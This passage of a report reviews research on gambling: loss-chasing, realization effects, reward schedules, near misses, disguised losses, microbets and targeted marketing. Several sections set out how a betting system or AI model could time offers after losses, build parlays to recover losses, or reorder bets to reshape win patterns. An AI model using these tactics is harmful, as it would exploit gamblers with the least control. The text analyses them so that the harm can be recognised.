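Now suppose the same bettor is down $100 and still measures gains and losses from the evening's starting balance. Stopping is worth −129. A win would bring the bettor back to zero, and a loss would leave them down $210, which is worth −249, so the bet is worth −124 on average. The bet now looks better than stopping, though it still costs $5 on average.

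| Down so far | Bet on offer | Value of stopping | Value of betting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $110 to win $100 | 0 | −42 | Stop |
| $100 | $110 to win $100 | −129 | −124 | Bet |
| $200 | $110 to win $100 | −238 | −240 | Stop |
| $200 | $220 to win $200 | −238 | −229 | Bet |

A bettor who is down $200 turns down a bet that would halve the loss and accepts one that would clear it, so the formula leads to rising stakes.

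A long shot can recover a loss with a smaller stake. A four-leg parlay at −110 a leg would recover a $100 loss with a stake of about $8 if it won. The formula alone values this bet at −130, almost the same as stopping. But according to prospect theory, people also overweight small chances, which tips the choice toward the parlay.

If the exponent were above about 0.93, the bettor who is down $100 would stop. The multiplier doesn't affect this choice, because every outcome is either zero or a loss. People vary in how they value losses, so even this theory implies that some will chase and others won't.

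Impaired control is a second explanation. A person may decide to stop at $50, still think at $80 that they should stop, and keep betting. In *Loss-Chasing, Alexithymia, and Impulsivity in a Gambling Task*, Breen and Zuckerman describe an experiment with a game that anyone who kept playing was bound to lose. Of 203 participants, 70 (34%) played until their money was gone. This doesn't show that they were unable to stop, since the stakes were small and supplied by the experimenter, and some may have kept playing to see what would happen. Rugle, in *Chasing*, an essay based on clinical cases, argues that gamblers also chase to meet emotional and spiritual needs. Winning the money back wouldn't necessarily end that kind of chasing.

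The third explanation is false beliefs about skill and luck. People who overestimate their chances have a reason to expect the next bet to win back what they lost, and *Positive Illusions* cites a large body of research in which such beliefs predict how people gamble. Sports betting makes these beliefs easy to keep, since a bettor can blame a lost bet on an injury or the referee and still trust the next pick.

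The reason a person chases losses affects what would help them. Accurate odds could help someone who believes a win is due, but would do little for the bettor in the table, who already knows the chance is even and wants to get back to zero.

### Paper losses and settled losses

That bettor accepts the second bet only because they are still counting from the start of the evening. A bettor who treated the $100 as gone and counted from zero would value the same bet at −42 and refuse it. Imas (2016) tested this idea in *The Realization Effect* by comparing paper losses, which exist only as a running balance, with realized losses, which the person has paid.

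In Alex Imas's first experiment, participants could bet up to $2 on each of four rolls of a die, with a 1 in 6 chance of winning seven times the stake. After the third roll, one group handed the cash they had lost back to the experimenter, and the other group only saw their balance. Among people who had lost all three rolls, those who had handed over cash cut their next bet by 15 cents on average, and those who had only seen their balance raised theirs by 23 cents.

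*Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) repeated the experiment in Germany with 203 people, of whom 115 lost the first three rolls. Those who paid their losses cut their bets by 12 cents, close to the original result. Those with paper losses raised theirs by only 4 cents. The gap between the groups was 42% as large as in the original experiment and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). So the evidence that settling a loss makes people more careful is better than the evidence that a paper loss makes them reckless, but neither is strong on its own.

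Merkle and colleagues then tested bets without a long shot on another 304 people and found no significant effect. This weakens the worked example above, which uses an even chance. The number of bets may explain part of the difference. *A Clean Slate* (Zhang, Imas and Clark, 2024) cites work in which people needed at least 27 rounds of fair lotteries before they began to chase losses. A four-round laboratory session is too short for that, but someone placing microbets could pass 27 bets during one match.

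Real gamblers show a similar pattern. Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, used slot machine records from a Swiss casino and treated gains and losses as realized when a customer left the building. Customers took more risk after losses within a visit, but less risk on the visit after a losing one. But leaving also gives people time to calm down, and some have less money when they return.

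Zhang, Imas and Clark tested the idea online with 689 people who had gambled in the past year, in roughly equal groups with no gambling problem, some risk, and a gambling problem. Each started with an imaginary $10 and chose what share of the balance to stake on each of nine bets. After the sixth bet, half withdrew what was left and deposited it on a second website. The others stayed on the first website and saw their balance and how much they had lost.

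Among people with no gambling problem, withdrawing lowered the next bet, as a share of the balance, by about 7 percentage points compared with staying. The effect was about 2 points in the at-risk group and 5.5 points in the group with a problem, and neither was statistically significant. These results don't show that withdrawing fails for problem gamblers, because the 5.5-point estimate is close to 7 and imprecise. The two higher-risk groups also lowered their bets after the losses whether or not they withdrew, so there was little chasing to prevent. The money was imaginary, which may matter most for people who chase losses.

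A betting app keeps losses on paper almost by design. After a losing bet, the displayed balance falls and the next bet is one tap away. Withdrawing the remaining money would make the loss feel final, but Zhang, Imas and Clark note that gambling sites may make the deposit button prominent, hide the withdrawal button in a submenu or refuse to pay out small balances. A message such as "you're down $100, and this bet wins $100" would go further by setting the bettor's reference point. In the experiment, people with no gambling problem who stayed on the first site saw how much they had lost, and on average they then bet more. The main experiment had no group without the reminder, so it isn't clear that the reminder caused the increase.

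### What people do after losing real money

Most gamblers cut back after a loss. Chen and colleagues analyzed 10.4 million rounds by 2,713 players of an online dice game. Players were about five to seven times as likely to end a session after a losing round as after a winning one. They rarely changed their stakes, and on average raised them slightly after wins but not after losses. The one sign of chasing was that they played faster after losing than after winning, though this may be because wins slowed them down rather than because losses sped them up. The difference in speed was smaller among players the operator classed as most involved than among casual players, the reverse of what one would expect if faster play after a loss were a sign of problem gambling.

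Similarly, players tend to take longer to return on another day after losing. In *Between-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino*, Zhang, Rights and colleagues (2024) studied 1.9 million sessions by 15,544 customers of British Columbia's provincial gambling site. Slot machine players took 8.6% longer to return after a loss one standard deviation larger than their own average, and returned 6.7% sooner after a win that much larger than average. Only roulette players returned sooner after larger losses, by 4.8%, and roulette made up 2% of the sessions. *Does Losing on a Previous Betting Day Predict How Long it Takes* reports that online horse bettors in Finland stayed away about 27% longer after a losing day than otherwise.

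These results contradict the idea that losing makes the typical gambler bet more, but they don't rule out a minority for whom it does. Suppose 90 of a site's 100 customers stay away 20% longer after a loss, and the other 10 come back in half the usual time. Customers would stay away 13% longer on average, and that average alone would not reveal the ten who return sooner. In the British Columbia data, the size of the win or loss, the type of game and the timing of the session explained 5% of the variation in return times. Adding differences between individuals raised this to 39%, though some of the increase probably reflects only that some people play more often than others.

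Lack of money may also hide chasing. Someone who has emptied their account can't keep gambling even if they want to, and may have to wait for payday. Zhang, Rights and colleagues suggest linking gambling records to bank records, which would show whether people return as soon as they are paid.

Zhang, Imas and Clark describe two older studies of people with gambling problems. In one, people who reported gambling problems returned to the venue an average of 11.3 days after a loss, compared with 15.1 days for other customers. That could be persistence, since people with gambling problems tend to gamble more often anyway, and these averages don't show how soon the same people return after a win. The other study compared 226 online sports bettors who had closed their accounts because of gambling problems with bettors who hadn't. Both groups lost money overall, but those who closed their accounts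 raised their stakes and lost more as the closing day approached. People often quit after heavy losses, so the mounting losses partly reflect how the researchers chose the sample, though the rising stakes are harder to explain that way.

### Cause of harm or sign of it

Suppose a bettor loses $110 at the usual odds and makes up to three more bets to win it back, each large enough to recover everything lost so far. The stakes are $121, $254 and $534. If each bet has an even chance of winning, the bettor breaks even seven times out of eight and loses $1,019 the other time. On average, this costs only $17 more than stopping after the first loss. But someone who tries it will probably break even several times before taking the large loss, and may come to think it works.

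It is harder to establish whether chasing also leads to gambling disorder. About 76% of people with the disorder report chasing, as do 51% of those who meet some of the criteria but too few for a diagnosis. This link is partly circular, because chasing is one of the nine diagnostic criteria and one of the nine questions on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Better evidence comes from a Swedish survey that followed people over time, in which Zhang, Rights and colleagues found that reported chasing was a stable predictor of a move to more severe gambling problems over five years. Chasing therefore often comes before more severe problems, but impulsiveness or existing debt could cause both.

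A review by Ke Zhang and Luke Clark (2020) covers the neuroscience and behavioral economics of chasing. Merkle and colleagues cite it for the view that chasing is a source of gambling problems. The arithmetic and the Swedish survey make that plausible. To test it properly, researchers would delay the next bet after a loss for some randomly chosen gamblers, then compare their finances and PGSI scores a year later with those of the other gamblers. The experiments above changed a single bet, and the records only show what people chose to do.

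Operators need to be able to recognize chasing to use it as a warning sign. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) tested five measures of chasing on the records of 16,771 online casino customers in Britain, Spain and Sweden, and compared the results with low, medium and high risk ratings from the casino's own monitoring software. One measure, close to the DSM-5 criterion, was whether customers bet more the day after a larger loss. It did not differ between the risk groups. The measure that best distinguished them was the share of sessions with more than one deposit, which averaged 5% for low-risk customers, 13% for medium-risk and 18% for high-risk.

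The monitoring software bases its ratings partly on spending and failed deposits, so some of that link was built in. The measure would also raise many false alarms, because there were 12 times as many low-risk customers as high-risk ones. Based on each group's averages and number of sessions, about a quarter of the sessions with repeated deposits came from high-risk customers and about two fifths came from low-risk ones. Repeated deposits are a reason to look more closely at a customer, but weak grounds for a firm conclusion.

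Results for sports betting are mixed as well. *Multidimensional Loss Chasing among Online Gamblers* (Edson, Louderback and colleagues, 2025) measured chasing through changes in stake, odds and the time between bets among 36,331 online sports bettors. Each measure on its own predicted the trajectory of a bettor's losses, but chasing mostly failed to predict the percentage change in net losses. It was also a poor predictor for 34,596 daily fantasy sports players. Researchers haven't settled which losses a bettor should be counted as chasing. *Investigating the impact of loss accumulation periods* (Edson, Tom and LaPlante, 2026) compared five options, from the latest bet to all losses so far. Online gamblers hold three accounts on average, so a bookmaker also sees only part of a customer's losses.

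### Choosing when to propose the next bet

A system that offered every customer a bet straight after a loss would probably do badly, because most people are less inclined to play then and more inclined after a win. A system that learned from each customer separately could do better by finding the few who return sooner after losing and prompting them at that moment. It could do this using only bet times, results and responses to prompts, without being told about loss-chasing. These customers would be most responsive then, which would benefit the operator's revenue, but some of them would also have the least control over their gambling.

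The choice of offer could make this worse. Some people stop after a loss only because they have run out of money, and a bonus bet at that point would let them keep going. An assistant that composes parlays could also build one to win back the exact amount lost, such as an $8 bet to recover $100. That bet would cost the bettor only about $1.40 on average, but it would lose 15 times out of 16, leaving the person slightly further behind and with the same reason to bet again.

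These are inferences from how people behave without such prompts. The studies above don't measure how much a well-timed offer would add, but an operator that tests its messages could measure this from its own records. An operator could also send no betting prompts for a day after a customer loses. It would lose little revenue from the many customers who stay away anyway, and most of the revenue it gave up would come from people trying to get even.

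## Variable reward schedules, near misses and speed of play

A bettor's decision whether to bet again depends on the last result and on the pattern of wins and losses before it. Psychologists call the rule that links actions to rewards a schedule of reinforcement. On a variable reward schedule, rewards come after an unpredictable number of actions. Experiments support part of the popular claim that this unpredictability is what makes gambling addictive.

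### Four kinds of schedule

The standard work on reward schedules is *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957) by Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner, who ran experiments around the clock for more than five years, mostly on pigeons that pecked at a key for food. Each peck moved a pen one step across a roll of paper that turned at constant speed, so a steep line meant fast pecking. Each rule for delivering food produced its own kind of line, which looked similar for pigeons and rats. When the experimenters changed the rule, the line usually changed at once.

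Ratio schedules count actions, and interval schedules measure time. Either can be fixed or variable.

| Schedule | When the reward comes | Everyday example | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of actions | A café card that earns a free coffee after ten | Fast, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | After a number of actions that varies around an average | A salesperson making cold calls | Fast and steady, with little pausing |
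| Fixed interval | For the first action after a set time | Checking the mailbox when mail comes once a day | Slow at first, faster as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | For the first action after a time that varies | Checking for a friend's reply | Slow and steady |

On a ratio schedule, acting faster brings rewards sooner, whereas on an interval schedule the extra actions earn nothing. On a fixed ratio, the moment just after a reward is also a natural time to stop, because the person knows the next reward is a long way off, but a variable ratio has no such moment. Skinner used gambling to illustrate the difference as early as 1953.

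### Why gambling is a random ratio

John Haw's *Random-ratio schedules of reinforcement* explains why it is slightly wrong to describe slot machines as variable-ratio schedules, as textbooks usually do. In his example of a variable-ratio schedule, wins come after one, two, three or four plays, in a mixed order. The chance of winning is 25% on the first play after a win, 33% on the second, 50% on the third and 100% on the fourth. In this example, a player who has just lost three times would do best to bet as much as possible.

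On a random ratio, every play has the same chance of winning, however long the losing run. Wins may still average one in 2.5 plays, but a losing run has no upper limit. The belief that a win is due is therefore correct for Haw's variable ratio but false for slot machines, roulette and lotteries.

Sports betting fits a little less well, because each match is a separate event and an expert may win more often than the odds imply. But a bettor with no special knowledge who keeps betting at the same odds has about the same chance of winning each time.

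Suppose this bettor places twelve $10 bets, each with a 1 in 4 chance of returning $38, which is a house edge of 5%. One possible evening looks like this:

| Bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Loss | Loss | Win | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss | Win | Win | Loss | Loss |
| Balance ($) | −10 | −20 | +8 | −2 | −12 | −22 | −32 | −42 | −14 | +14 | +4 | −6 |

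The wins came on bets 3, 9 and 10. The bettor lost $6, the average loss for a 5% edge on $120, but was ahead after the third and tenth bets. After five straight losses, the ninth bet still had a 1 in 4 chance of winning. A machine on a fixed ratio of four would have paid on bets 4, 8 and 12 and cost the same $6, but without the suspense, because the bettor could have predicted each win.

### When the wins stop

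Extinction is the gradual end of a learned behavior after its reward stops. People and animals rewarded only some of the time usually continue the behavior longer than those rewarded every time. Psychologists have studied this partial reinforcement extinction effect since the 1930s.

*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one explanation, that someone used to occasional rewards needs more failures to discover that the rewards have ended. If a machine always pays, one loss is enough. If it pays on every fourth bet, the player can tell after four losses in a row. If each bet has a random 1 in 4 chance of winning, it takes eleven straight losses before the probability of such a run from bad luck alone falls below 5%. For a four-leg parlay that wins 1 time in 16, it takes 47 straight losses.

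*Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) studied 122 people playing a simulated slot machine. Each spin cost 3p and a win paid 20p on average. Some participants won 70% of spins and others won 30%, and the gap between spins was either 3 or 10 seconds. Once a participant had built up £10, the machine stopped paying out without warning, and the participant could gamble or skip on each of 50 more spins.

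| Wins before the machine stopped paying | Gap between spins | Spins gambled after wins stopped (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 seconds | 26 |
| 30% | 3 seconds | 19 |
| 70% | 10 seconds | 6 |
| 70% | 3 seconds | 8 |

James and colleagues' regression implies these averages. People used to rarer wins kept gambling through two to four times as many losing spins. More impulsive people also kept going longer. The effect of the longer gap is less certain, because James and colleagues excluded three people from the group with rare wins and long gaps who quit almost at once and said £10 had been their target. With about 30 people in each group, including them would lower that group's average from 26 to about 23.

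The game also differed from real gambling because it was profitable. Even participants who won only 30% of the time gained an average of at least 3p per spin until the wins stopped, so they had good reason to expect more. A real bookmaker's bets also never stop paying altogether. Extinction stands in for a long losing run, but in a real losing run the next bet has the same chance of winning as always.

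### Do variable rewards make gambling addictive?

People don't necessarily prefer the reward schedule that keeps them playing through losses. In one study, while wins were still coming, participants who won 70% of the time gambled more often than those who won 30%. *The relationship between reinforcement and gaming machine choice* (Haw, 2008) examined 33 players who switched between gambling machines. The share of money a machine had paid back predicted which one they chose, but the frequency of wins did not.

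Haw also argues that researchers pay too much attention to the average win rate. He placed 856 bets on a real slot machine that paid about once in 2.56 plays. More than 35% of the wins came on the play right after another win, compared with 25% on a variable-ratio schedule with nearly the same average. Players may plausibly notice these quick wins, and the length of losing streaks, more easily than the average. But there is little evidence that early luck matters. James and colleagues cite an experiment in which a big win had no effect on how long people kept gambling. A comparison of variable and random ratios also found no difference in behavior, though it included only 20 students betting pretend money.

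The biological argument comes from work on dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning about rewards, which Zack, St. George and Clark (2020) reviewed in *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction*. A summary from the Centre for Gambling Research at UBC, where Clark works, mentions an experiment in which the dopamine response was strongest when a reward had a 50% chance, and also when the size of the reward varied most. This doesn't fit easily with the extinction results, because uncertainty about winning is greatest for even-money bets but persistence through losses is greatest for long shots. Gambling companies offer both, so either theory can explain almost any product after the fact.

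A more basic objection is that many harmless activities also have variable reward schedules. Anglers and birdwatchers don't know which attempt will succeed, but few of them get into financial trouble over it. Lotteries have a random ratio schedule with extremely rare wins, so by the extinction argument they should be the most compulsive games. James and colleagues note that lotteries are often the most popular form of gambling, yet people see their risk of harm as very low.

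A variable reward schedule can't be enough on its own to cause gambling harm. Speed of play also matters. Someone who enters two lottery draws a week gets 104 results in a year, while someone placing sixty microbets a match gets more than that in two matches. A gambler also has to be able to lose more than they can afford, which isn't true of a birdwatcher, whose rewards are also variable, or of someone who buys one ticket. The person matters too. The pathways model, a leading theory of problem gambling that James and colleagues discuss, proposes that some people develop a problem mainly through conditioning by the game, others through emotional vulnerability, and others through impulsive and antisocial traits. Variable rewards are part of the explanation for all three groups, but most people who encounter such rewards come to no harm.

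### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. Unlike a basketball player whose shot hits the rim, a gambler can learn nothing from a near miss, because the machine picks each result at random. Skinner nevertheless suggested that near misses encourage people to play, at no cost to the machine's owner. Some machines produce them more often than the look of the reels would suggest. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* describes weighted reels, which make the symbols next to the jackpot symbol come up especially often.

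The best-known evidence on near misses comes from *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009). Forty volunteers played a game with two reels of six symbols. The player or the computer chose a symbol on the left reel, and the player won 50p if the right reel stopped on the same one. The right reel stopped on the chosen symbol on a sixth of spins and one position away, which counted as a near miss, on a third of spins.

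Players found near misses less pleasant than other losses. They also said near misses made them want to keep playing more than other losses did, but only when they had chosen the symbol themselves. Most of this increase came from spins in which the symbol passed the winning line and stopped just beyond it. Clark and colleagues suggest that people mistake a near miss for a sign of growing skill, which would explain why the increase depended on players choosing the symbol.

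They then scanned 15 other people during a longer version of the game. Near misses produced more activity than other losses in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, two areas that also responded to wins. The increase in the insula was larger in people who scored higher on a questionnaire on mistaken beliefs about gambling, but a correlation among 15 people is weak evidence.

The experiment shows that a near miss feels different from an ordinary loss. It doesn't show that near misses make people gamble more, because the players had no money at stake on a spin and the researchers recorded how much they wanted to continue, not whether they did.

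Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the studies that measured persistence and found inconsistent results. In one often-cited experiment, near misses came up on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After the wins and near misses stopped, the three groups played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more spins. Most of the evidence that 30% is the most effective rate comes from this experiment, and a handful of very persistent players could have produced the difference. In another well-known study, every win came right after a near miss, and 75% of near misses were followed by a win on the next spin. Players who kept going after a near miss were responding sensibly to a pattern that real machines don't have. Records from 36 casino roulette players showed no effect of near misses on how long they played or how many bets they placed.

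Pisklak and colleagues ran their own test with eight pigeons, which pecked for food on a random ratio of five, with three colored lights in place of reels. When the food stopped, the wins became near misses in one condition and equally frequent "far misses", in which the first light already showed a loss, in the other. The pigeons pecked an average of 613 times with near misses and 784 with far misses. In a second version with a different display, the averages were 678 and 573. Neither difference was statistically significant.

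The researchers then gave the same kind of game to 296 students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents one time in five. The wins stopped after 300 plays, when 178 students were still playing. Near misses again made no significant difference to how long they continued. The evidence favored no effect over some effect by little more than two to one, so a small effect remains possible.

In a last experiment, eight more pigeons learned that one colored symbol meant food and another meant none, and about 99% of their pecks at the two symbols went to the first. When the food stopped, the pigeons were no more persistent when they saw the food symbol on 80% of trials than when they saw it on 20%. If such a strong signal doesn't prolong play in this kind of test, we can't learn much about near misses from it. This undermines the studies that found an effect and also makes the null results from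 the first two experiments less informative.

The belief that near misses prolong gambling has persisted even though the evidence for it has weakened. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026) still reports that near misses on 30% of spins increase persistence. Near misses do seem to make people want to continue, but whether they keep people gambling for longer is an open question more than seventy years after Skinner raised it.

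### Parlays that fail by one leg

A parlay produces near misses without the special reels of a slot machine. If each leg has an even chance, a four-leg parlay wins 1 time in 16 and fails by exactly one leg 4 times in 16. The bettor therefore sees an average of four near misses for every win, or six with a six-leg parlay. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against DraftKings and FanDuel call parlays especially addictive for this reason, according to Popular Information's *New lawsuit alleges DraftKings and FanDuel are digital heroin* (2026).

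Clark and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that losing a parlay by one leg would motivate people, since bettors usually choose the legs and can take three correct picks out of four as proof of skill. Pure guessing gets exactly three of four even-chance legs right a quarter of the time. If personal choice is what matters, a parlay written entirely by an AI assistant might have less of this effect than one the customer built. An assistant that suggested three legs and let the customer pick the fourth could restore the effect. Nobody appears to have tested this.

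In *More frequent use of live sports-betting features is associated with increased risk*, Farrell, Bennett and Myles (2026) surveyed 85 Australian bettors who scored 5 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index and 84 of similar age and gender who scored lower. The two groups used parlays about equally often, averaging 3.08 and 3.12 on a five-point scale. The scale didn't measure how much they staked or how many legs they combined, and either could differ between the groups.

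### Losses disguised as wins, and cash-out

Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations like those for a win. Mike Dixon and colleagues called these results "losses disguised as wins."

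Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues used a simple model of a slot machine to show that playing more lines makes prizes far more frequent, and that most of the additional prizes are smaller than the bet. Haw saw the higher frequency on a real machine. Over 428 bets on 10 lines, he won a prize once in 3 plays, and his longest run without one was 12 plays. On 20 lines, he won a prize once in 2.2 plays, and his longest run without one was 7. Playing more lines does bring more small prizes, so a player could reasonably conclude that it means more wins, but the player also stakes more and loses money faster.

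Players respond to disguised losses much as they do to wins. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* cites an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which novices' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose equally after both and more than after ordinary losses. The sounds cause part of the confusion. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020), players treated disguised losses more like losses when they were paired with a negative sound, as measured by how long players paused before the next spin. This is better evidence than exists for near misses, since behavior changed along with feelings. But the study measured brief pauses, not gambling problems, and these results don't show that people who encounter more disguised losses spend more.

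Sports betting has a partial equivalent in cash-out, which lets a bettor settle a bet before the event ends at a price the bookmaker sets. Suppose someone stakes $50 at −110, so a win would return $95.45. The team falls behind, its chance of winning drops to 30%, and the bet is now worth about $28.64. The app offers $26 to settle. If the bettor accepts, the balance goes up by $26 and the screen may show a cheerful confirmation, but the bettor has lost $24. The bookmaker has also earned a second margin of $2.64 on the bet. According to an article in The Conversation, cash-out could disguise an overall loss as a win.

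Cash-out differs from a slot machine's fanfare because the bettor chooses it, and taking $26 can be a sensible way to limit a loss. It also settles the loss, which made people more careful with the next bet in Imas's experiment. But people in that experiment handed over cash, whereas cash-out puts money into a betting account, where it can be bet again while the match is still going.

In Farrell and colleagues' survey, the higher-risk group used cash-out more often (2.54 compared with 2.10). They also bet on more days, about eight a month compared with four, so they had more bets to cash out of. The difference may come from how much they bet rather than from the cash-out feature.

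### Speed

A slot machine can take a bet every 2.5 seconds. At $1 a spin and a 5% edge, an hour of nonstop play costs $72 on average. A bettor who places a $1 microbet every 30 seconds at the same edge loses an average of $6 an hour, and a single $1 bet on the result of a three-hour game costs an average of 5 cents. Unless people cut their stakes to match, faster play costs more even if it has no psychological effect.

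Speed could also weaken control because it leaves less time to reconsider or for an urge to pass. Harris, Gous and colleagues (2020) write in *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal* that studies consistently find that problem gamblers prefer faster games and that these games are associated with larger losses and more difficulty quitting.

The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* found only one experiment on slowing a game down. Newall and colleagues assigned 1,002 experienced online gamblers to roulette at normal or reduced speed. Those on the slow version gambled less money but spent more time playing. This is good evidence that a speed limit can reduce losses, but weaker evidence that slow games are less absorbing. In James and colleagues' study, participants who rarely won kept playing for longer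 when the gaps between plays were longer. James and colleagues also cite work in which an enforced break without a message made gamblers keener to continue. Slower play may therefore reduce hourly losses without making it easier to stop.

Sports bettors used to stake money before a match and wait hours for the result. Betting during the match shortened that wait. In the complaint that Popular Information reported on, the plaintiffs say that bets on events within a game made up 54% of the money staked on DraftKings' sportsbook app in 2025.

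*Who Bets on Micro Events (Microbets) in Sports?* (Russell, Hing and colleagues, 2019) reports who places microbets, based on a survey of 1,813 Australian sports bettors.

| | Met the criteria for problem gambling | Had no gambling problem |
|---|---|---|
| Placed microbets | 78% | 5% |
| Did not place microbets | 29% | 28% |

Russell and colleagues concluded that microbets appeal almost exclusively to people with gambling problems, and that banning them would therefore affect few others. The microbettors were also younger and more impulsive, and took part in more kinds of gambling.

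There are two reasons for caution about the 78%. The 29% among other bettors is about seven times the rate among Britain's past-year gamblers, so the sample must have included a far larger share of people with problems than the betting public does. Microbets are also inconvenient in Australia. According to an article in The Conversation, Australian-licensed operators can't take online bets once a match has started, so customers must telephone or go to a venue. People who go to that trouble are likely to be unusually committed gamblers. Where a microbet is one tap away, more casual bettors will try it, and the share of microbettors with problems should fall even if the product is just as dangerous.

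The survey also can't show whether fast bets cause problems, people with problems look for fast bets, or impulsiveness leads to both. According to *Clinical Correlates of Sports Betting*, the data come from a single survey in 2016. Farrell and colleagues matched their two groups on age and gender to rule those out as explanations, and still found more in-play betting in the higher-risk group (2.21 compared with 1.69 on the five-point scale). Watching matches inside the betting app was also more common in that group. They found no difference for proposition bets, but their question combined microbets with season-long and "exotic" bets, so that result is weak evidence about speed.

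Account records, which don't rely on memory, show the same association, with some exceptions. *The Relationship Between In-Play Betting and Gambling Problems* cites an analysis of customers of bwin, a European betting site. In-play sports betting was the only type of gambling still associated with possible problems after the researchers controlled for 15 other types. But James and colleagues describe account data in which in-play bettors staked more in total, placed fewer bets and had smaller net losses than other sports bettors. The case against microbets therefore rests on consistent associations, a sound argument about cost per hour and one good experiment with roulette. An experiment that randomly assigned some customers to slower microbets would be much more convincing.

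### Changing the pattern without changing the odds

The operator of a slot machine sets its schedule in software, and regulators can inspect it. A sportsbook can't decide who wins a match. It can decide which bets a customer sees first, what stake to suggest and how soon to suggest another, and these choices determine the pattern of wins and losses the customer meets. Here are four ways to stake $100, all built from even-chance bets at −110:

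| What the app proposes | Results | Average wins | Average parlays lost by one leg | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $100 bet | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | $4.55 |
| Ten $10 bets | 10 | 5 | 0 | $4.55 |
| Fifty $2 microbets | 50 | 25 | 0 | $4.55 |
| Ten $10 four-leg parlays | 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 | $17.00 |

The top three rows cost the same, but one customer gets a single result and another gets fifty. Each leg has the same price in every row.

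A system can also adjust the pattern of wins and losses during play. If a bettor's $10 bets each win 1 time in 4, the next bet after five straight losses would normally lose 75% of the time. If the app instead put a heavy favorite with a 90% chance at the top of the screen, and the bettor took it, that bet would lose only 10% of the time. If this happened after every five-loss run, runs of six or more losses would become about seven times rarer. At a 5% edge, the win would bring a profit of 56 cents, after losses of $50. Every bet would carry its ordinary odds, but the bettor would no longer be on a random-ratio schedule, because the system would be choosing when wins were likely.

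Bonuses can push bettors toward bets that win less often. In Farrell and colleagues' survey, 57% of bettors said they were more likely to bet on long shots with bonus funds than with their own money, and the higher-risk and lower-risk groups were alike in this. The higher-risk group was more inclined to deposit money immediately to qualify for an offer. A bonus can therefore prompt a betting session and also shift it toward long shots.

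None of the experiments above tested a system that arranged bets in this way, so the size of any effect on how long people gamble is unknown. To detect the pattern, an inspector would need to check the sequence of bets the system offered each person, because the odds alone would look normal.

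## Targeting by personality and targeting by behavior

An operator can choose bets and offers for a customer in several ways. The crudest is to segment customers by age or place and send everyone in a group the same message. Psychographic targeting matches messages to a person's inferred personality, motives or values. Behavioral targeting matches messages or offers to what the person has done, such as past bets and deposits.

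Take an invented customer, a 31-year-old in Cleveland who bets on basketball. The same bookmaker could approach this person in three ways:

| Approach | What the bookmaker uses | What it infers | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Age and city | Probably follows the local team | The same ad for tonight's game that goes to everyone in Cleveland aged 25 to 34 |
| Psychographic | Social media pages about parties and stand-up comedy | Extraverted | "Game night is better with the whole crew" |
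| Behavioral | Two years of bets, mostly four-leg parlays on payday evenings, and a record of accepting deposit offers but ignoring boosted odds | Will probably deposit about $50 at seven tonight | At 6:45, a $10 bonus bet for depositing $75, with a four-leg parlay already on the bet slip |

Targeting by behavior requires no theory of the person's personality, and the bookmaker already has the data. According to *The Privacy Parlay*, Weisser's legal essay on American sportsbooks, the law requires operators to verify customers' identity and location. Operators also monitor spending, preferred games, time of day and length of session, and add data from advertising networks and social media. Weisser argues that they use these profiles to send offers when people are most susceptible, such as after a loss. The evidence for this is weak because it consists of counts of gambling messages, such as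 the 6,282 recorded during one year's basketball and hockey finals. Those counts measure how much operators advertise, but not whom they target or when.

The two kinds of targeting overlap, because software usually infers personality from behavior. Someone who deposits four times in one night is probably more impulsive than average. A system that sends this person offers at midnight would be acting on that impulsiveness even if nobody had labeled it.

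### Matching ads to personality

Psychographic targeting became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting company that closed in 2018. Its chief executive promoted its supposed success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities, according to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, but this was a sales pitch. The best-known experimental evidence comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), who ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook and related services for *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*.

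The researchers started with a database that paired the Facebook Likes of millions of users with their answers to a personality questionnaire. Liking a page called "Making People Laugh" was associated with extraversion, and liking the science fiction series *Stargate* with introversion. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes, so the researchers could reach mostly extraverted or mostly introverted audiences without data on any individual.

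In the first campaign, they showed ads for a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women. Designers had written half of the ads for extraverts and half for introverts, and each audience received both kinds. Of every 100,000 women who received ads matched to their personality, about 15 bought something, compared with about 10 of those who received mismatched ads. That is a 54% gain, or one more purchase for every 19,000 women. Matching did not change how many women clicked.

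The second campaign advertised a crossword app and matched its ads to people's openness, the preference for novelty over convention. People who saw a matching ad were 31% more likely to install the app, but nearly all of the increase came from people low in openness.

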